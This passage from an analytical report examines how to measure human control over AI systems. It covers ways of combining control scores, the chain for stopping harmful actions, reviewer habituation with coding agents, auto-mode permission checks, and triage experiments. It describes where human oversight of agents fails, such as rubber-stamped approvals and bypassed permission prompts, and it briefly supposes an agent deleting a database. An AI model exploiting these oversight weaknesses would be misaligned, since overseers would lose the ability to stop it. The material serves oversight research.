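All of these methods need a definition of "reason", and the Delft group uses the word for intentions, goals and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this hides an ambiguity between motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires a person acts on, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action.

A person's motivating and normative reasons usually agree, but they can differ when the person makes a mistake. Suppose a driver wants to overtake because the road looks clear, but a van is approaching behind a bend. The driver has a motivating reason to pull out and a normative reason to wait. If the car detects the van and stays in its lane, it tracks the normative reason but not the motivating one.

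Veluwenkamp contends that tracking should concern normative reasons. The tracking condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which a person with an irresistible addiction lacks control. Such a person acts on motivating reasons, namely the desire for the drug and the belief that taking it will satisfy that desire, but can't respond to the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, the addict would have control under the theory.

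This creates a difficulty for anyone who also wants tracking to show who is responsible. On classical utilitarianism, everybody has the same moral reason, which is to bring about the most happiness. The operator's reasons are then the designer's reasons too, so finding that a car follows them can't tell us which of the two should answer for a crash. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- reject theories on which everyone shares the same reasons, which would rule out many versions of consequentialism;
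- track motivating reasons after all, and find a new justification for doing so;
- let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, which also suits measurement. It means reporting tracking and tracing as separate scores, so that the car's good behaviour can't hide the fact that no one can answer for it.

Following only normative reasons also has drawbacks. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund. The addict should not make the trip, but many people would object to a car that refused to drive there. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose setting explicit moral boundaries for the system in advance. These might forbid a car to drive across lawns, for example, but leave the choice of destination to its passengers.

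A practical compromise would be to score the car twice, once against what the driver wanted and once against what the facts supported. With the hidden van, a car that waits does badly on the first score and well on the second. At the casino it is the other way round. Where the scores differ, investigators could ask whether the car was right to obey or overrule the driver. The first score requires care because preliminary Delft research found that drivers' intentions don't always match how they drive, so software that infers what people want from their driving may get it wrong.

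### When reasons don't settle the choice

Better information about people's reasons may still leave several acceptable choices. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. One explanation is that the reasons have no common unit. We can compare the volumes of two cylinders with a formula, but we have no unit for comparing the justice of two immigration policies.

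This is a serious objection to the weights in the cyclist example, which make sense only if a passenger's minutes and a cyclist's fear belong on the same scale. Giving every reason a numerical value on the proximity scale would require the same assumption. But Kozlovski points out that some comparisons don't need a unit. A policy that rejects immigrants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. Likewise, a car that crossed the line and passed close to the cyclist would frighten the cyclist and still break the rule, while serving the passenger no better than a wide pass. Engineers can discard that path without choosing any weights.

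For the remaining paths, they could try every set of weights that a reasonable person might defend. If the same path always ranks first, the disagreement about weights makes no practical difference. If the top path changes with the weights, as it does in the example, the calculation can't determine which path is best and somebody has to choose.

Kozlovski describes two accounts of how to make such a choice. In the first, the decision-maker picks a more precise definition of their goal. In the second, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person creates a new reason to prefer one option by committing to it. The second account suits career choices better than traffic, because a manufacturer that fixes the weights also commits the cyclist to that choice.

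The choice also affects tracing. Kozlovski argues that if a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could reasonably have chosen another, the doctor can't justify the recommendation by citing the patient's age or general health, because other factors favoured the other patient. The doctor needs to know what trade-off the designers built into the system. A car's tracking score should therefore come with a record of who set the weights and why, so that the cyclist's family knows whom to ask after a crash.

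## Combining the components and following them over time

An organisation that has measured an operator's predictability, time to intervene, understanding and authority will probably want to combine the four scores into one. Depending on how it combines them, an operator who can't change anything may appear to have a fair amount of control.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose each component has a score from 0 to 1. In system A, the operator forecasts failures well (0.9), usually has time to act (0.8) and understands the outputs fairly well (0.7), but has no authority (0). In system B, the operator scores 0.6 on all four components. In system C, the operator scores 1 on the first three components and 0.6 on authority.

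| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

A and B have the same average score, although A's operator can only watch. The tie depends on giving all four components the same weight. If authority gets slightly less than a quarter of the weight and the other three share the rest equally, A scores higher.

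Using the lowest score avoids this problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to affect events, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. If each of these is necessary, none can make up for the absence of another. The evaluation cascade that gave the self-driving car 2 out of 5 follows the same logic. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply it in reverse by scoring how automated a system is in three respects and keeping the highest score, because a single weakness can be enough to allow harm.

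This rule ignores every component except the worst, so B and C get the same score even though C's operator is better off on three of the four.

The product separates all three systems and is still 0 when a component is missing, but it falls whenever someone adds a component scored below 1. If an assessor splits B's understanding into "understands the situation" and "understands the system", and scores both at 0.6, the product drops from 0.13 to 0.08 even though the operator hasn't changed.

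A profile reports the four scores separately. It can't rank every pair of systems, and busy readers may average the scores anyway, but it shows A's managers what to fix.

Good control in one respect also doesn't reliably predict good control in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Such actions include running commands and reading files, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general. Even so, a profile should probably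 have separate rows for reviewing code and approving actions.

### Ranks and weights

Averaging scores makes sense only if equal gaps between them represent equal differences in what they measure. Srivastava and Sah score decision authority as 0 when the human decides, 0.5 when the human approves and 1 when the system decides. The order is clear, but nobody has measured whether human approval lies exactly halfway between the other two.

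The numbers assigned to the roles can change which operator has the higher average. On a scale reversed so that higher scores mean more control, a reviewer who approves decisions (0.5) and has an understanding of 0.5 averages 0.50, while a manager who makes the decisions (1) but has an understanding of only 0.1 averages 0.55. If approving counts as 0.8 instead, which keeps the three roles in the same order, the reviewer's average rises to 0.65, above the manager's. Using the lowest score instead of the average does not entirely avoid the problem, because it assumes that 0.5 for authority is as bad as 0.5 for understanding.

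Weights raise a similar difficulty. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for how much control a state has over a cyber weapon:

| What the state can do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Understand the weapon | 0.25 |
| Predict its actions | 0.25 |
| Override it in real time | 0.30 |
| Intervene before an action becomes irreversible | 0.10 |
| Audit its decisions afterwards | 0.10 |

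With these weights, a weapon that nobody can override can still score 0.70. A weapon whose actions become irreversible as soon as they become visible can score 0.90, even though any override would come too late.

The paper calls the weights illustrative. It also proves that raising one score never lowers the total, and concludes that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total". That conclusion holds only if the other scores stay the same. A state could give up the override completely, losing up to 0.30, and still increase its total by raising understanding and prediction from 0.2 to 0.9, which adds 0.35.

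Most of the people who might choose the weights have an interest in the result. A manufacturer would benefit from favouring whatever its product does well, and an employer from favouring whatever is cheapest to improve. The people the system could harm have the most at stake but are rarely asked. At a minimum, whoever chooses the weights should fix them before seeing any scores and publish the reasons for them.

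### The share of harmful actions stopped

Probabilities avoid both problems, because they have a natural scale and a standard rule for combining them. To stop a harmful action, an operator has to notice it, act in time and have an override that works:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{override works} \mid \text{noticed, in time})$$

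In earlier examples, a reviewer noticed 80% of errors and an operator acted in time in 79% of cases. An operator with both of these rates and an override that works 90% of the time would stop 0.8 × 0.79 × 0.9, or about 57%, of harmful actions. The other 43% would get through, even though each step succeeds at least 79% of the time. An operator who noticed every harmful action would still stop only 71%.

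Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it, or the same failure may count twice. In the benefits office's override drill, 22 of 40 attempts succeeded (55%), but six failed because they came too late. The second step already covers lateness, so the third step should use 22 of the remaining 34, or 65%. With that figure, the operator stops 41% of harmful actions.

Testing each step separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half the failures are dramatic and half are quiet. The operator notices every dramatic failure but acts in time in only 60% of them, because they develop fast. The operator notices 60% of the quiet ones and would act in time in 98%. Separate tests would again find rates of 80% and 79%, but the operator would actually stop 53% of harmful actions rather than 57%. The most reliable test is therefore to plant a harmless imitation of a harmful action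 and record whether the operator stops it. The rates for individual steps then help explain the failures.

This chain of probabilities fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Successful intervention requires that the overseer can act and that the action is feasible in the circumstances. Monitoring corresponds to the first step of the chain, and intervention corresponds to the other two.

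The chain estimates the reduction in likelihood. Srivastava and Sah's formula adds severity:

$$\text{Expected loss} = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{average severity}$$

If 1% of decisions are harmful failures and each one that gets through costs $10,000, the expected loss is $100 per decision with no oversight and $43 with this operator.

The middle term has to be a probability, so a score for automation can't be used in its place. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They estimate the firm's automation at 0.9 and its maximum exposure at $500 million, then use the 0.9 as the probability of harm and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But the 0.9 is a judgement about how automated the trading was, and a single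 loss isn't enough to establish how likely the failure was.

### What the chain leaves out

The chain counts actions rather than damage. If 99 harmful actions would cost $1,000 each and one would cost $1 million, an operator who stops 57 of the $1,000 actions prevents about 5% of the loss. The chain also treats every intervention as either in time or too late, but harm often builds up over time. If Knight Capital had lost money at a steady rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have saved about $390 million.

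The score also leaves out false alarms, so an operator who immediately rejected everything would score high. In Gaube and colleagues' most demanding form of oversight, the overseer also has to rely on the AI when it works well, because mistaken interventions can also cause harm.

The largest omission is control that people exercise before the system runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a "sandbox", a restricted environment where it may act without asking for approval. Whoever set the sandbox's limits controlled what those actions could affect, even though nobody approved each one. Gaube and colleagues point out that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting agents,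 so these systems may need such limits set in advance. They also describe slower kinds of oversight, such as developers retraining a system after noticing a pattern of errors.

Predictability belongs here as well, because the failures that an operator avoids by not using the system never enter the calculation.

Good preparation can lower the operator's score. Suppose 100 harmful actions would occur in a year, and the operator would stop 57 of them. New limits then make 50 of the 100 impossible, including 40 that the operator would have stopped. The operator would now stop only 17 of the remaining 50.

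| | Before the limits | After the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 100 | 50 |
| Stopped by the operator | 57 | 17 |
| Share stopped | 57% | 34% |
| Harmful actions that get through | 43 | 33 |

The operator's score falls from 57% to 34%, yet fewer harmful actions get through. Organisations should therefore report both the share of harmful actions stopped and the number that get through for a fixed amount of work.

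### One bad minute in an hour

All of these scores can change during a task. If an operator has full control of an agent for 59 minutes and none in the minute when it permanently deletes a customer database, the average for the hour is 59/60, or 0.98.

One alternative is to weight each minute by the damage that could occur in it, and another is to report the worst moment. The table compares this hour with one in which the operator also loses contact for a minute, while the agent is idle and can't do harm. It assumes the minute of the deletion accounts for 90% of the first hour's possible damage.

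| | Control lost during the deletion | Control lost while the agent is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weighted by stakes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Worst moment | 0 | 0 |

Only the weighted score distinguishes the two hours. But it depends on an estimate of the stakes, and an assessor who thought the deletion carried half of the possible damage would give the first hour 0.50 instead of 0.10. Stakes are hardest to estimate for the surprises that matter most. The score at the worst moment doesn't depend on that estimate, but over a month it will nearly always be 0, because every connection fails at some point.

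A practical compromise is to count the irreversible actions and report how many took place while the operator could have stopped them. A result such as "197 out of 200" is easy to check, and investigators can then examine the other three. Averaging over all actions would not work, because if 0.8% of them are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, an operator who controlled only the reversible ones would still average 0.992. Anthropic also warns that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

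Human control can be weakest when people need it most. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. As in the queueing example, a moderate rise in requests can make the wait several times longer.

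The power cut also hit mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) drew attention to the risk when robotaxis lose contact with the people who assist them. A company that measured its response times only on ordinary days would learn little about surges in requests or lost connections, so drills should include both.

Control may also be weak just after a handover to a driver, and it can drop abruptly without a handover, as in Saad and Meyer's "Responsibility Cliff".

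### Weeks of habit

Over weeks and months, operators may check less, change their settings or lose skills. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They take up the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies, so their argument depends on how strong those studies are.

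Some of the best evidence on habit comes from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
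| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation for the rise in approval of agents' code. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient, and the agents' submissions didn't get shorter.

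The study did not measure the code's quality, however. If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues consider the drop in comments a sign of declining effort, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong also has less to write. Individual reviewers also differed, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

Planted errors make it easier to measure the quality of human decisions, because the right answer is known. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with its coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

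In ordinary use, people reject 3% of such requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity $d'$ was about 0.8 and their criterion $c$ about 1.5, so they had some ability to recognise danger but refused only when very suspicious. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session suggests that an operator's score can depend heavily on when the test takes place.

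People also change how often the system has to ask for approval. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This doesn't prove that individuals changed, because people who use a tool that many times may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic later reported that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

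These figures don't necessarily mean that people are giving up control, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Control would appear to fall if measured only by approvals and to rise if measured only by interruptions, and neither measure would show whether users stopped the right actions. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct.

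Long unsupervised runs are not the norm everywhere. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the figure is rising. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. If that pattern is general, close review of individual actions is least likely for the agents that need it most.

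Loss of skill is harder to observe, because the AI's help can conceal it. Gaube and colleagues attribute it to reduced practice and missing feedback, among other causes, and cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about beginners, who may never acquire the skills they need to supervise the system. They also describe a possible feedback loop: developers often train AI models on human feedback, so future models may learn from any careless approvals in the training data.

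Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, as do Yu and colleagues. Rotation may keep reviewers alert, but it also gives each of them less experience of how the system fails, so their forecasts could get worse. An organisation that tries rotation should test predictability as well as the catch rate.

Detecting drift takes more data than most organisations will have. Testers need about 290 planted faults before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. At five planted faults a week, one reviewer would need more than a year for each half of the comparison. Pooling reviewers, as with intervention drills, could give an answer within weeks.

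### Updates and new defaults

A software update can suddenly change how much control an operator has. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. In these sessions, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Before, the user had to approve the actions. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it, so two people with the same software and job title may have quite different roles.

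OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reduces requests for human approval by a factor of about 200. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions went beyond the sandbox and would previously have required the user's approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three.

Such changes can reduce harm and human control at the same time. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But the chain for human control should not count those blocked commands, because the user neither noticed the danger nor stopped it. They should count toward the system's reliability, or toward the control exercised by the people who wrote the rules for the automated check.

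The remaining requests may get more attention. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests they think harder about a few important questions than about hundreds of minor ones.

Auto mode also creates a new kind of handover. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That user may not have been following the task, and may have approved very little by hand for weeks. A test of auto mode should therefore include this handover.

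Evaluators should report every score for control with the system version and settings it applies to. Ordinary drift may justify a new test every few months, but a change to the defaults calls for one immediately, even if the operator's screen looks the same.

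## Testing whether a measure captures control: the hospital triage experiment

Retesting operators is worthwhile only if the test measures control. A measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures the concept in its name. Testers can't check a control score the way they would check a bathroom scale with a known weight, because they have no known amount of control to compare it with. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), an economics paper, describes the usual solution, which it credits to Cronbach and Meehl. Researchers work out from theory what the concept should be related to and what it should be distinct from, then check whether the scores fit those predictions.

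### Four questions for any measure

| Question | Usual name | What a good answer would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Do measures of the same thing agree? | Convergent validity | Reviewers who rate their understanding highly also catch more seeded faults |
| Do measures of different things differ? | Discriminant validity | The authority score is not just a second score for understanding |
| Does the score move when testers deliberately change control? | Experimental or known-group validity | The score falls when testers disable the override |
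| Does the score predict who prevents harm? | Predictive validity | High scorers later stop more harmful outputs |

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, lists seven kinds of evidence for validity, including convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. It also separates disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how to measure it. Whether control includes obeying official guidelines is a dispute about meaning, and no experiment can settle it.

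The first two questions are best answered together. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed doing this by measuring several concepts with several methods and comparing the correlations, as *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) recounts. Suppose a hospital measures its reviewers' understanding and authority by questionnaire, and also by seeded faults and an override drill.

| Correlation between | If the questionnaires work | If they measure general optimism |
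|---|---|---|
| Understanding by questionnaire and by seeded faults | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Authority by questionnaire and by override drill | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Understanding and authority, both by questionnaire | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the last column, reviewers who are confident in one component are also confident in the other, regardless of their ability. Confidence was also a poor guide to success among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

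For the third question, researchers sometimes compare groups they already know to be different. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), for example, checked a questionnaire by comparing people who had used "AI lovers" with people who had not. Such groups may also differ in other ways, so deliberately changing control is better, as Douer and Meyer did indirectly when they gave students weaker and stronger systems. The score should also stay the same when testers change something other than control, such as how helpful the system is.

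### Triage under "code black"

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested three measures of control in an experiment reported in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025). They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared a "code black", in which doctors would have to choose which patients got the last beds.

Twenty-one people with no medical training played the doctor in a simulated emergency unit. In each of four rounds, they faced 16 patients, who arrived in quick succession. Each patient had to go to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. Participants had a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines and could follow their own judgement where the guidelines gave no clear answer. The rounds used four arrangements:

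- the participant worked alone;
- an agent provided statistics and advice, and the participant decided;
- the participant and an agent divided the patients, and the agent handed over some of the difficult choices;
- an agent decided about every patient, using the guidelines and values that the participant had stated beforehand.

Everyone worked alone first and then tried the other three arrangements in random order. The researchers measured three things they consider components of meaningful human control.

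| Measure | What it should capture | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Whether participants feel in control | Ratings of four statements, and contentment with four decisions shown to them again |
| Normative control | Whether the team follows outside rules | Share of decisions that complied with the guidelines, according to an experienced ambulance nurse |
| Moral control | Whether the team follows the participant's own values | +1 for a decision that fits the participant's values, −1 for one that conflicts with them, 0 for neither, averaged over the round |

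The values concerned age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants stated, for instance, whether married people with children at home should have priority for a scarce bed.

| | Alone | Agent advises | Patients divided | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
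| Compliance with guidelines | Lowest | Second highest | Highest | Third highest |
| Moral control (−1 to 1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. The shortage of beds often made compliance impossible, so this figure is not as bad as it looks. Compliance differed significantly between every pair of arrangements except working alone and leaving everything to the agent. The moral scores did not differ significantly from each other, and their overall average did not differ significantly from zero.

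### Were the measures sensitive enough?

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that two of their three measures were "sufficiently sensitive" to detect the effects of the different arrangements. They exclude the measure of moral control from this conclusion.

The paper defines subjective control as the ratings of control and contentment, and neither differed significantly. The evidence it cites for subjective control mostly concerns other responses. When the agent decided everything, participants liked the task less, found it less believable and reported less "moral load", meaning the effort of weighing right and wrong. Of the three measures, only compliance clearly detected a difference.

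The distinction between moral load and control is also unclear. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of the same task, with a questionnaire of eight statements about control. The 2025 paper uses four of these statements, such as "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients", to measure moral load and the other four to measure subjective control. Under the old definition, the researchers could have said that scores on part of the control questionnaire did change.

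The two halves may not have responded very differently either. Kendall's W measures how much participants agree when ranking the arrangements, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The published statistics imply a W of 0.17 for moral load, which was significant, and 0.11 for subjective control, which was not. In such a small study, chance could easily explain that gap. The results therefore don't show that participants felt equally in control in every arrangement.

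The statements would be flawed even with a larger sample, because they cover keeping an overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, but not whether the participant could change what the agent did. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that someone with no control over the agent could still be pleased with how it distributed care. They also doubt that people can accurately recall how a decision felt, and suggest having participants re-enact decisions during an interview.

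Interviews with the seven health professionals who did the task in the earlier study gave a clearer result. They described a strong sense of control when the agent advised them, some control when they divided the patients with the agent, and none when the agent decided everything. Some noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it, but this did not make them feel in control. All seven tried the arrangements in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected their answers. Still, feeling in control seems to depend heavily on being able to intervene, which the tracking condition does not require.

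### Why did people working alone comply least?

Compliance was lowest when participants worked alone, even though they made every decision and had no agent to control. This raises doubts about compliance as a measure of control.

Practice may explain part of the result, because everyone worked alone first and the training beforehand did not include triage. Another likely explanation is the agent's help, since the agent provided information in one arrangement and took over some of the patients in another. If so, compliance partly measures how well the team performs, regardless of whether the human or the agent is responsible.

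If the researchers had programmed the agent with the nurse's answers, the agent deciding alone would have complied about as often as the beds allowed. "Normative control" could then have been highest in the arrangement where the participant could not intervene.

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure because a team may follow the guidelines by coincidence. But they also argue that systematic, sustained compliance generally demonstrates normative control. A well-designed agent would also comply systematically, and this would be neither a coincidence nor evidence of control by the person supervising it. It might be evidence of control by the agent's designers, but the experiment was meant to measure the participant's control.

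Compliance was higher when the agent shared the patients with participants than when it decided about all of them, although it used the same triage formula in both cases. This comparison is more favourable to the measure because it suggests that participants contributed something the agent lacked. Comparing how the same agent performs with and without a person isolates human control better than comparing a person who has help with one who doesn't.

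The answer key is also flawed, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant might send a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward to save the last intensive-care bed for somebody who needs it more. Under the key, this could count as a violation even if it saved a life. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants planned ahead in this way, but they can't confirm it with their design. They recommend having several experts judge decisions in context.

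More simulated patients survived when the agent advised or shared the work. Compliance was highest when the human and the agent divided the patients, but the test statistics suggest that survival was highest when the agent only advised. The arrangement that scores best on the measure may therefore not be the one in which the most patients survive. This is only a hint, because the survival figures come from a simple health model that the researchers don't claim is medically valid.

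### An agent that followed the values and scored below zero

The strangest moral score, an average of −0.14, came when the agent decided everything, even though the researchers had programmed it with each participant's values. In their example of how these values could change a decision, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers, and two patients have the same moderate symptoms and low fitness. The agent gives an unmarried 28-year-old male librarian a score of 1.2, which means treatment at home, and a married 62-year-old female nurse a score of 2.6, which means a ward bed if one is free.

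The scoring may be at fault, because it counts sending a favoured patient home as a conflict with the participant's values even if that patient is only mildly ill. Someone who gives nurses priority for scarce beds probably doesn't want a nurse with mild symptoms to take a bed from a dying librarian. A better test would compare patients who are equally ill and equally fit, and check whether changing only their age or profession changes the decision. This is the same method as the paired road scenes suggested earlier for testing tracking.

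Van den Bosch and colleagues offer other explanations. Participants may have had no firm views on these factors, the patient cards may have been too abstract to engage their feelings, and the questions may have been too simple to make them think deeply about their values. These could explain why people's own decisions didn't match their stated values, but they are less convincing for the agent, which applied the stated values however shallow they were.

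### A stronger test

A better experiment would change time, understanding and authority one at a time. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal with similar conditions for overseeing medical AI. The triage arrangements changed several of these at once, along with the amount of help. Testers could instead keep the agent, the patients and the planted errors the same and vary the rest:

| What testers change | What should change | What should stay the same |
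|---|---|---|
| Seconds available per patient | Chance of acting in time | Share of attempted overrides that the software accepts |
| Bare recommendation or full patient file | Ability to tell wrong advice from right | Time available |
| Power to overrule the agent or only to comment | Share of overrides that take effect | Ability to tell wrong advice from right |

Two versions of each factor give eight combinations. Changing one factor will sometimes affect others, since people with more time can read more of the file and may understand it better. Before they start, testers should write down which effects they expect. They should also run a separate comparison in which only the agent's accuracy changes. If the control score rises just because the agent makes fewer mistakes, it has the same flaw as compliance.

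The format of the information should be tested separately. In *Just Following AI Orders*, biased recommendations influenced both clinicians and non-experts who had to choose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. When the same kind of system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) also describes an experiment on bias, in which people did TNO's triage task with either a biased or an unbiased agent.

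The main outcome should be the harm that the supervisor prevents, which fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, propose using methods such as simulation to check that unintended harm stays below an acceptable level. A very good agent could pass this check without supervision, so testers also need to run the agent alone on the same cases. If 20 of 100 patients come to harm with the agent alone and 12 with a supervisor, the supervisor prevents a net 8. Testers should report harm prevented and harm caused separately, because a net 8 could mean 8 prevented and none caused, or 15 prevented and 7 caused.

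This design would also help show which way of combining the components is right. If it is the average, good understanding should partly make up for lacking the power to overrule the agent. If it is the lowest score or the product, people without that power should prevent almost no harm, however well they understand the case.

To find out whether the score predicts who prevents harm, testers should measure control first and harm later, using different cases and different kinds of error. If the same planted faults determined both figures, a strong correlation would not show that the score predicts harm prevention. The score should also improve on predictions based only on each person's skill at triage. Testers could measure that skill in a round where each person works alone, provided that the round comes at different points for different people.

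The experiment would need more people. With 21 participants, a comparison of two arrangements has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the participants' individual changes between the two arrangements. Detecting a difference half as large with the same probability would take about 80 people.

The participants should include professionals, though *Do as AI say* found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. Testers should also repeat the study at several hospitals, where staffing and rules about overrides differ. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must check validity again whenever they use a measure in a new context. Faas and colleagues point out that research on how people work with AI typically consists of short laboratory studies, so some of the work should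 last for months.

### A partial test with firefighting robots

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) carried out part of such a test in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They published their hypotheses in advance and had 72 people supervise two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other. The less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to the person, and the more autonomous one left 19%. Participants could take over any decision or give it back.

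The researchers scored five things from 0 to 1: how much control participants felt, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they took over the right decisions and how responsible they felt. As in the evaluation cascade, the lowest of the five became the score for meaningful human control. This score averaged 50.6% with the less autonomous robot and 46.9% with the more autonomous one, a statistically significant difference.

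The score therefore moved in the expected direction, but it changed by only 3.7 percentage points when participants received almost four times as many decisions. This may be because the measure uses the lowest score. Understanding of the robot was the most common weak point, and receiving more decisions doesn't necessarily improve it.

Part of the difference also follows from the scoring rules. The researchers set an ideal threshold for how morally sensitive a decision had to be before a person should make it. The more autonomous robot kept some decisions above that threshold, and participants lost points if they didn't take them over. Because the less autonomous robot kept none of these decisions, a participant who never changed who decided would get a perfect score for this component with that robot but could lose points with the other. That may be fair, since the less autonomous robot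 divides the decisions better, but those points reflect the robot's design rather than anything the participant does.

Participants took over more decisions when a robot's explanation described the possible consequences, but the explanations had no detectable effect on the overall control score. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal threshold is subjective, and that they recruited participants from their university and personal contacts. They also designed the task to be achievable, and most participants rescued every victim. This left little room to test whether people with higher control scores prevent more harm.

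## How the figures are gamed and misread

A score for human control can mislead even if the test behind it is sound. People game a score when they change their behaviour to raise it without improving control, and misread it when they take a genuine figure to mean more than it does. Preventing gaming requires different incentives or a harder test, while reporting a second figure alongside the first may be enough to prevent misreading. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that the operator rejects or replaces, is easy to game and to misread.

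### The override rate

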